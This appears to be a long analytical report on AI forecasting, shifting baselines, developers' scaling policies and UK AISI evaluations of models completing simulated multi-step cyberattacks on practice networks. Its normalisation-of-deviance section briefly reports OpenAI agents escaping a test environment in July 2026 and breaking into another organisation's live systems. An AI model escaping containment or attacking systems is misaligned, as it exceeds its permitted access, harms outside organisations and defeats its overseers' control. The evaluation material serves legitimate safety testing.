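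In other answers too, respondents gave later dates for some individual achievements than for AI doing every task. They gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years, by 2050, which is three years after their date for every task. They also expected machines to replace surgeons and AI researchers later than 2047. Respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because mostly different people answered each question, and a problem that no human has solved may not count as a task that human workers do. AI Impacts could easily test the effect of question order by asking half of the task group to name and date the last task before they date every task.

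The groups' instructions also differed, as only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably matters little. It could explain the gap only if the occupation group expected a disaster that would hold AI back for half a century, and 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of question order and the adoption reading, though nobody has tested either.

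### A particular danger rated above the general one

Researchers in the survey also made something close to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and another group for the probability that this will happen because people are unable to control advanced AI.

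The event in the specific question is one way for the event in the general question to occur, so it can't be more likely. But Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for the specific question and 5% for the general one. The average was also higher for the specific question, at 19.4% among 661 people compared with 16.2% among 1,321. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The 2022 survey had the same medians.

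Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. This supports the critics of detailed disaster stories and shows that the respondents' expertise in AI did not prevent the effect. The difference is modest, however. The researchers' median answer to the general question was 5%, so they were already taking the possibility seriously without any story.

### Forecasts of the whole that moved without the parts

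If people built their forecast of the whole from forecasts of the parts, the two should move together, but between 2022 and 2023 they hardly did. The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later.

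Most of the specific tasks were only about ten years off, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the forecast time until AI could do every task fell by about a third, a far larger proportion than for the specific tasks. Odder still, 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the date for AI doing every task had moved earlier.

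ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests one reasonable explanation. A researcher who saw one program write essays, code and poems might not change their forecast date for any single skill by much, but might conclude that a single method would cover many more skills than they had expected. Alternatively, people may answer the question about the whole based on their general mood about AI, which had changed. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

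AI Impacts also asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years would, at the same pace, have 20 years to go. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that the other respondents gave for every task and far below the 93 years for every occupation. So in 2023, specialists' answers about their own areas did not imply a much longer timeline than the answers of people who considered all tasks at once. This counts against the idea that judging capabilities separately always leads to complacency, although the areas researchers work in don't cover all human work.

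### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasts have changed considerably since then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI ones. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

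Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

Only three months earlier, in August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that its forecast dates had barely changed. An estimate from the AI evaluator METR then changed them. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive version, had given a chance below 4% of so large a factor by November.

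The project's model was built to combine separate trends, and it already included the loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecasters had misjudged the size of one quantity in that loop, and because the loop feeds on itself, a modest surprise in that quantity moved the final date by more than a year. The error is therefore not clear proof that they had looked at separate trends and failed to combine them.

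Yet a laboratory's pace is itself the combined effect of how fast its staff write code, how well they choose experiments and how much computing power they have. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If AI had reached the expected level in each skill but the combination had sped up research more than expected, then the forecasters did fail to combine the parts correctly. They looked for the source of their error but could not reach strong conclusions. To find out next time, they would have to record forecasts for the separate skills as well as for the overall pace, and check which forecasts were wrong.

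The new dates also depend heavily on an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Several cruder extrapolations in the update give 2027 or 2028, but some use staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them, which may overstate the benefit.

Elsewhere, forecasters have plainly misjudged a single trend rather than a combination of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions by LEAP, the institute's standing panel of experts, for scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of the problems soon after the survey closed. AI has also improved at mathematics far faster than the 2023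 respondents expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own figures, meant to show what would happen if existing trends continued, were also too low. Much of the recent surprise can therefore be explained by people expecting each measure to rise more slowly than it did, without assuming a particular failure to foresee how capabilities combine.

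Forecasters still disagree widely. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on how to grade such predictions, reports that LEAP's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in April and May 2026. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, which hardly explains a difference of more than twenty years.

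Forecasts of the whole are also hard to grade. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP deals with this problem by asking its members to predict one another's future judgments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress fits best. The institute first presented this figure as a 23% probability of the scenario itself, then corrected it after criticism. A forecast of a score on a programming test can be graded without a panel's judgment, which is one advantage of forecasting the parts.

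### Automated AI research as an amplifier

The AI Futures Project's revision is mainly about the job of AI researcher. In 2023 AI researchers predicted that their own job would be among the last to be automated, later than surgery. If the project is right, their job will be one of the first, which matters for combined threats because faster AI research could improve speech, vision, planning and robot control at the same time. Separate forecasts for these areas would then all be wrong in the same direction.

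In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer each time was "about even chance".

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They said it amplifies other risks, because it could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. This reasoning judges a capability by its effect on the others, whereas a program that tunes other programs looks harmless on a list of separate dangers. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Twenty-five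 people chosen for interview can't represent the whole field.

Concern about the pace of development may also have spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

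### What the public worries about

The public also gives different answers about AI in general and about particular uses of it. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The same respondents thought, by 49% to 15%, that AI did more to help than to hurt people looking for products online, but 53% thought it did more harm than good to the privacy of personal information. These two answers are not enough to work out the general one, and a poll about other uses would have found different opinions.

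By contrast, most AI researchers expected the overall outcome to be good, even though 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. These views are consistent, since a technology with many serious dangers may have benefits that outweigh them. A report on "what experts think of AI" can therefore give an optimistic or alarming picture depending on which question its writer picks.

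Small changes to a specific question can also change the answers. Grace and colleagues compare several polls from 2023 on AI and jobs. Three quarters of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68% of voters were worried about mass unemployment, and in a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs. Of the AI researchers, 47% were seriously concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues suspect that the results differ partly because the questions described outcomes of different severity.

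Some critics fear that talk of AI as one enormous threat draws attention away from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

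Readers seem able to worry about AI as a whole and about its parts at the same time. However, the experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines, and people can express both worries without giving anything up. The two concerns could still compete when resources are limited, such as when a ministry has to decide where to send its ten safety inspectors.

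## How small steps change the standard of comparison

Anyone who asks whether AI has become dangerous has to compare today's systems with something. If they always compare them with last year's systems, a long series of modest advances may never seem significant.

Suppose each new version of a model scores 20% higher than the previous one on some useful measure, such as the length of the tasks it can finish. After ten new versions, the score is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times where it started, but a reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one will have reported a 20% improvement ten times. The absolute gains also grow. The first is 20% of the starting score and the tenth is about 103%, roughly five times as much.

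Whether people really judge change this way is a question for psychology, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

### Fish stocks, unusual weather and frozen lakes

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in a short 1995 essay that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation then starts from a lower level. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of three successive careers, only about 34% of the fish remain, but nobody has seen a loss of more than 30%. The essay did not measure how scientists' baselines change.

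In Pauly's account, the baseline moves because new people replace old ones. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that it can move much faster. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. Their fixed reference was the average temperature for the same county and week in 1981–1990. Counties had warmed or cooled by different amounts since then, so the researchers could check whether people commented less on an unusual temperature where they had already lived through several years of it.

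People commented on unusual cold at a cold time of year, but they no longer did after more than five such years in a row. Comments about humid heat seemed to fade even sooner, though those estimates are less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent part of that period.

Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted and no longer suffered. They measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still worsened mood after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. By this measure, people had got used to the conditions without getting better at coping with them.

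The researchers then applied the moving baseline to high-emissions climate projections. The United States warms enormously by 2100 compared with a fixed baseline, but with the moving baseline the average year is only slightly warmer than people expect, and about one year in four is cooler.

However, someone can stop posting about the heat and still know that the climate is changing. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they suspect that people get used to floods and wildfires less easily.

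They call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Real frogs leave the water as it heats up, if they can get out. The story is only a metaphor and isn't evidence about people.

Showing people the same trend in a different form can make it look larger. For the 2025 paper *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. They analysed answers from 766 of the 799 people they recruited. On a scale from 1 to 10, the lake group rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5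 on average, and the temperature group rated it at 6.6. When 235 people saw graphs based on records from five real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

One reason seems to be that yes-or-no data make a gradual change look sudden. In a further experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake graph thought it contained an abrupt change, as did 56% of those who saw a temperature graph, though none of the graphs contained one. People who thought they saw an abrupt change also rated the effect of climate change higher. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect abrupt changes also falsely detected them more often in yes-or-no data, so the error may not be unique to humans. Emotion may also contribute, since people can no longer skate on a lake that doesn't freeze.

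Participants in the experiment saw eighty years at a glance, and even the temperature group gave an average rating of 6.6 out of 10. The experiment therefore does not show that people overlook slow change when they can see the whole record. Someone following AI sees one release at a time, so a chart that goes back to the first version might help more than a more prominent announcement of the latest one.

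Capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards, turn a gradual trend into a yes-or-no event. If successive versions of a model succeed at some attack 46%, 50% and 54% of the time and the threshold is 50%, people will probably notice the middle version most, although it improved no more than the next one did. That attention is useful if it prompts somebody to act at the right time, but misleading if people conclude that the previous version posed no danger.

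### When a solved problem stops being called AI

The baseline for AI can also move because people change what they count as AI. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the "AI effect" as a tendency to assume that a task needs intelligence until a machine can do it, and then to decide that it doesn't. Alan Turing anticipated something like this in a 1948 report, observing that we are less inclined to see intelligence in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

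Speech recognition is a common example. Many people once considered it a problem for AI. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that once phones and smart speakers did it accurately, many people came to see it as an ordinary tool. People who say "that's not really AI, that's just..." may be reserving the term for machines with general intelligence, or they may have changed their minds about what counts as AI.

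If this happens widely, someone assessing combined threats may list AI's abilities but leave out the ones that work so well that nobody thinks of them as AI any more. Yet a person building a larger system would choose those parts first because they are reliable. The voice-controlled cart at the beginning of this report needs speech recognition as much as it needs the newer parts.

The evidence for the AI effect is mostly anecdotal, though, and Hawley offers an argument without data. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro ran the most relevant experiments. They asked about 800 people to read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and then to rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Ten were shared with AI, such as using language and recognising faces, and ten were distinctively human,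 such as having a sense of humour.

People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. But they did not rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential. The researchers had expected that they would, as the usual account of the AI effect would predict. The experiment measured ideas about human nature, so it doesn't show whether people stop calling speech recognition AI.

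A Gallup poll from late 2024 comes closer to that question, but two news reports describe its main result in opposite ways. Both report that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, such as a navigation app or a social media feed, in the previous week. According to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025), nearly two thirds didn't realise it. According to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025), 64% did report using such products, which would leave about a third unaware. Either way, tens of millions of people use AI without recognising it. This may not be an example of the AI effect, which requires people to have changed their minds, because they may never have thought of a navigation app as AI.

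Other polls have asked what people first associate with AI. In February 2026, 29% of the 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 3% search engines. Speech recognition is not among the answers that at least 3% gave. Pew had not asked this question before, so there is no trend to report. In an older YouGov poll that offered ten options, robotic automation came first with 20%, followed by text-generation tools with 13%. The difference between the polls could come from the wording alone.

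Better evidence would be easy to collect. YouGov has also asked Americans whether ten specific technologies are examples of AI. If pollsters asked about the same ten every year, they could see whether people stop calling a technology AI as it becomes reliable.

People who replace every test that AI passes aren't necessarily being unfair to machines. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two explanations for the habit. People may be rigging the tests to keep feeling superior, or they may be learning what intelligence is. Many researchers learned from a chess program that a machine can play superb chess and do nothing else, which is a discovery about chess. Risk assessors don't need to settle this dispute. A transcription program is just as useful to a fraudster whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, so assessors can list what systems do without using the word "AI".

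### How organisations get used to warnings

Developers and regulators may not keep a steadier baseline than the public, even though they have written standards, test records and staff whose job is to notice danger. The best-known reason for doubt is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

For years, engineers had seen and openly recorded that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. But each time a shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, and managers treated the successful flight as support for the next one. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the next morning's freezing weather, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

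Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation repeatedly departs from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new norm. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. The managers who approved the launch believed that it was safe. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 the burden of proof had shifted to those who doubted it.

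Past success was weaker evidence of safety than it must have felt. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the previous 24 had all ended safely. If every flight had carried a 10% risk of disaster, there would still have been an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). The record could rule out a very high risk, but not a smaller one that most passengers would still refuse to take. It also provided little evidence about the risk of launching in a frost.

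In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They look for four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work feel like an obstacle.
- Past success creates false assurance.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them (Vaughan's term is structural secrecy).
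- Outside overseers gradually lose their independence.

Besides *Challenger*, they use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The Boeing case fits the problem of small steps especially well. The flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down was at first a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and found acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

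The comparison with AI is most persuasive on two points. Developers largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft. Each model that people use without catastrophe also makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. But a safe record is weaker evidence for AI than it was for the shuttle, because the next model is a different and more capable system, while a shuttle on its 25th flight was at least the same kind of machine as on its 24th.

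The evidence that the process is already under way in AI companies is thin. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof there has shifted just as it did at NASA. The works they cite for this include a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book, neither of which can show how any company has made release decisions since. They have more direct evidence of warnings. Several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly that products took priority over safety. OpenAI also reported that in July 2026 some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's live systems. Whether OpenAI has normalised such events depends on what it did next, which the paper does not examine.

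The choice of cases limits the argument too. All three ended in disaster, and the researchers chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends badly. A review they cite found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered, but this is less surprising than it sounds because the review looked at studies that had applied the concept.

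Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. "Consistency is not proof", they write, and the same departures and policy changes would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also employ people who have read about *Challenger* and publish at length on how their own products could go wrong, which NASA's managers did not do. The paper is best read as a hypothesis drawn from well-regarded earlier work. It also proposes a test, which requires a closer look at the companies' rules.

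### What a new model is measured against

A developer's rules must specify when to test a new model and what result is acceptable. We can apply three possible rules to the earlier example of ten versions, each scoring 20% higher than the last.

| Rule | Versions that trigger it |
|---|---|
| Test any version that scores at least 50% above the one before | None |
| Test any version that scores at least 50% above the last one tested | 3, 6 and 9 |
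| Add safeguards once a version scores four times the starting level | 8 |

The developer never runs a test if it compares each version with its predecessor, but if it compares each with the last version it tested, the small steps add up until they trigger one. Testers who ask only whether the model is much more dangerous than the last one they tested could still approve versions 3, 6 and 9 in turn, because only the fixed level limits how dangerous the series can become.

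Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, combined a relative trigger for testing with a fixed standard for judging misuse risk. The company had to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It also had to test every three months, however small the steps in between, to catch gains from further training and better tools. For misuse, the policy compared the model's help with what people could get from sources other than AI, such as search engines and textbooks, so the baseline does not rise when a company releases another model.

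Anthropic's October 2024 revision explicitly set the last comprehensively assessed model as the reference point for the trigger. It kept the factor of four but allowed six months of accumulated improvements instead of three. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy again, around risk reports that it would publish every three to six months. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version puts more weight on fixed capability levels, called High and Critical.

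The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI guards against chains of comparisons. A developer can do less work on a model that is similar to, or safer than, a reference model, but the reference must itself have gone through the full assessment, with an exception for older models. A developer therefore can't declare version 2 similar to version 1, then version 3 similar to version 2, and so on.

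In late 2026, fixed capability thresholds are still central to the leading developers' frameworks, at least in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. They protect against drift only while they stay fixed, and companies can rewrite their own policies. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are serious conditions, but the last is easier to meet when the rival's release has already raised the overall risk. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite another's release to justify adjusting its own requirements.

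Barkett and colleagues propose collecting every published version of these policies and coding whether each revision made the rules stricter or looser. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow competitors' releases and the wording should become more permissive over time. A single revision isn't enough to tell which is happening. Anthropic's change from a three-month interval to a six-month one, for example, might give testers time to do a proper job, or it might just make room for faster releases. Dozens of revisions from several companies could show a pattern, and the documents are already public.

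### The case for gradual release

Small steps also have advantages, and some developers choose them. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse along the way. It later defended gradual release more generally, arguing that people and institutions need time to understand and adapt to AI.

The alternative to ten steps of 20% may be a single step of 520%, which everyone would notice. But schools, banks and police forces would meet the new system without having practised on weaker ones, and legislators would have to write rules for something that nobody outside the company had used. A company that withholds its models may also keep improving them, so the public could be comparing AI with a baseline years out of date.

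Wide use also reveals faults that testers miss. If a model makes some dangerous mistake once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, while ten million uses will produce around ten cases. It is better for those cases to occur in a weak model than in a strong one. Barkett and colleagues mention a well-known dilemma that supports the same conclusion: a technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects, but they don't understand them until it is in wide use.

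The strength of the case for gradual release depends on whether society actually adapts. In Moore and colleagues' study, a fall in public comment looked like adaptation until they checked people's mood. For AI, the equivalent check is to measure the harm itself. It is adaptation if banks catch a growing share of AI-written scams, but it may not be if newspapers merely stop reporting them. Gradual release is also a weaker answer to the accumulative hypothesis, in which the damage from each step remains while people get used to it.

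Releasing models in small steps exposes faults early only if the weaker models already have them. A model that can't yet plan a long attack won't show what happens when a later one can, so ten uneventful releases might wrongly convince people that the next will be safe too. The July 2026 escape exposed a serious problem before the agents were in ordinary use, but it also harmed another organisation's systems.

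Barkett and colleagues accept releasing AI in stages, but they object to schemes in which the next stage goes ahead unless somebody proves there is a problem, because engineers faced that same demand the night before the *Challenger* launch. They would require positive evidence of safety before each stage and give the power to halt to people who aren't responsible for meeting the release date. Before a release, staff would also have to imagine that it had failed and write down the decisions that could plausibly have led to the failure.

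A company can release models gradually and still judge all of them against the same fixed level, which keeps most of the benefits of small steps. This takes time at every stage, which is hard to accept when a competitor is not waiting. It also works only if the company can return to an earlier stage. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it when something goes wrong. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't undo the release because other people have copies.

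## Evidence on whether AI capabilities add up to more than their parts

Gradual release works only if people can tell how much each step adds. How much a step adds depends on how an AI system's capabilities combine in a whole job, which is hard to guess from its scores on separate exercises.

### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a job has 32 steps, and an AI system has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each one. If a single failure ends the attempt and failures at different steps are unrelated, the chance of finishing the job is p³².

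| Success at each step | Average number of steps before the first failure | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

Someone who gave the system ten attempts at the job would probably never see it finish, whether it got 80% or 90% of steps right, even though its error rate is half as high at 90%. The rise from 95% to 99% looks minor on a chart of single steps, but it takes the system from usually failing the whole job to usually finishing it.

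The calculation shows the shape of the curve, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular system will perform. Real steps vary in difficulty, and their outcomes are related. A system that misunderstands the job at the start will make related mistakes throughout, while one that understands it well has an advantage at every step. If all 32 steps succeeded or failed together, a 90% success rate per step would give a 90% chance of finishing, rather than the 3% for independent steps.

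The assumption that one failure ends the attempt matters even more. A system that succeeds at each step 70% of the time, with one try per step, finishes about one job in 90,000. Three tries per step raise the completion rate to 42%, and four raise it to 77%. Retries help only if the system notices that a try has failed and the failed try does no lasting damage. Both conditions hold for a programmer whose code won't run, but not for a surgeon.

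### How bottlenecks hide the other parts

As in the earlier five-stage example, one weak step can hold back the whole job. If the system succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of the steps and 20% of the time at the remaining one, it finishes 15% of its attempts. Perfecting the other 31 steps would raise that only to 20%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a bottleneck of this kind in biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AI systems with search tools could find the pieces of DNA needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. But they struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. An assessor who tested only the search would have overestimated the systems, while testing only the finished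 design would have hidden how much of the work they could already do and how little was left to fix.

Better tools can also ease a bottleneck without any change to the model. In late 2024, the average success rate on a set of programming problems was almost 40% higher with the best outside scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and divide up its work) than for the best model with only a basic scaffold. The gap had narrowed by the time of the report, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the problems had become too easy.

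### One simulated attack, two ways to score it

Some of the clearest evidence about whole tasks comes from cybersecurity, where AISI gives models both isolated exercises and complete simulated attacks. In an isolated exercise, the model must find a weakness in a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The simulated attacks take place on a practice network called a "cyber range". One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, poorly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

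In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded at isolated expert-level exercises 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model could complete any of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Multiplying the isolated score would have given a far too reassuring forecast. If each of the 32 steps had been an expert-level exercise with a 73% success rate and no second tries, the model would have finished about one attempt in 24,000. Most of the steps must have been easier than that, and the model could try again when something failed.

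The unfinished attempts also suggest that some steps were harder than others. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts, so the seven that fell short averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard and independent, and three in ten attempts completed them all, the failed attempts would average only about 12. With only seven failures, the difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the hardest steps come late.

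The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. The average number of steps therefore rose from 16 to 22, a sizeable but unremarkable improvement, while the success rate rose from zero to three in ten. The success rate reflects harm more closely, since an attacker who gets halfway may gain nothing. The step count is more useful as a warning because it was rising while the success rate was still zero.

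A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In the simple chain, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to raise the success rate for the whole attack from three in ten to six in ten. With so few attempts, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

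The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure there was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. When a model gets stuck early in a chain of steps, the test can't measure the abilities needed for later ones.

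These two versions shared a name, which caused some confusion about whether the model was a leap at all. People who saw no jump had looked at a different version from those who saw a large one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that several early benchmark results came from the weaker version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

### What a test leaves out when it stops early

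AISI also tracks the length of the isolated exercises that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models improved faster than that. AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per task. Without that cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a length. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest exercises on every attempt, even with the cap.

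A tight limit keeps the trend measurable, but it can hide what a model can achieve with more time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They gave the models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the usual token limits, though by very different amounts. Newer models generally used the extra tokens better, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

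Part of the difference between generations therefore lies in how well a model can keep working, check its work and recover from mistakes. Short tests barely measure this ability, but a model needs it to combine separate skills into a finished job. A developer who compares two models only on short tests could wrongly conclude that they are nearly equal on tasks that take a day. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit.

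In the cyber tests, though, a model learned immediately when it had finished the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that on some benchmarks this feedback greatly affected how much repeated attempts helped. Outside a test, an AI system often has to work out for itself whether it has succeeded.

### A network without a planted route

The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it for models to find. AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The model's only instruction was its final goal, to gain administrative control over the research part of the network.

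AISI published results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. All three models in this table come from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a high success rate, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

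The choice of measure matters here too. GPT-6 Astra was an enormous advance when counted by success or failure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve on it. But GPT-6.2 Astra did the job in about a third of the time and for less than half the money, which would matter a lot to anyone planning many attacks.

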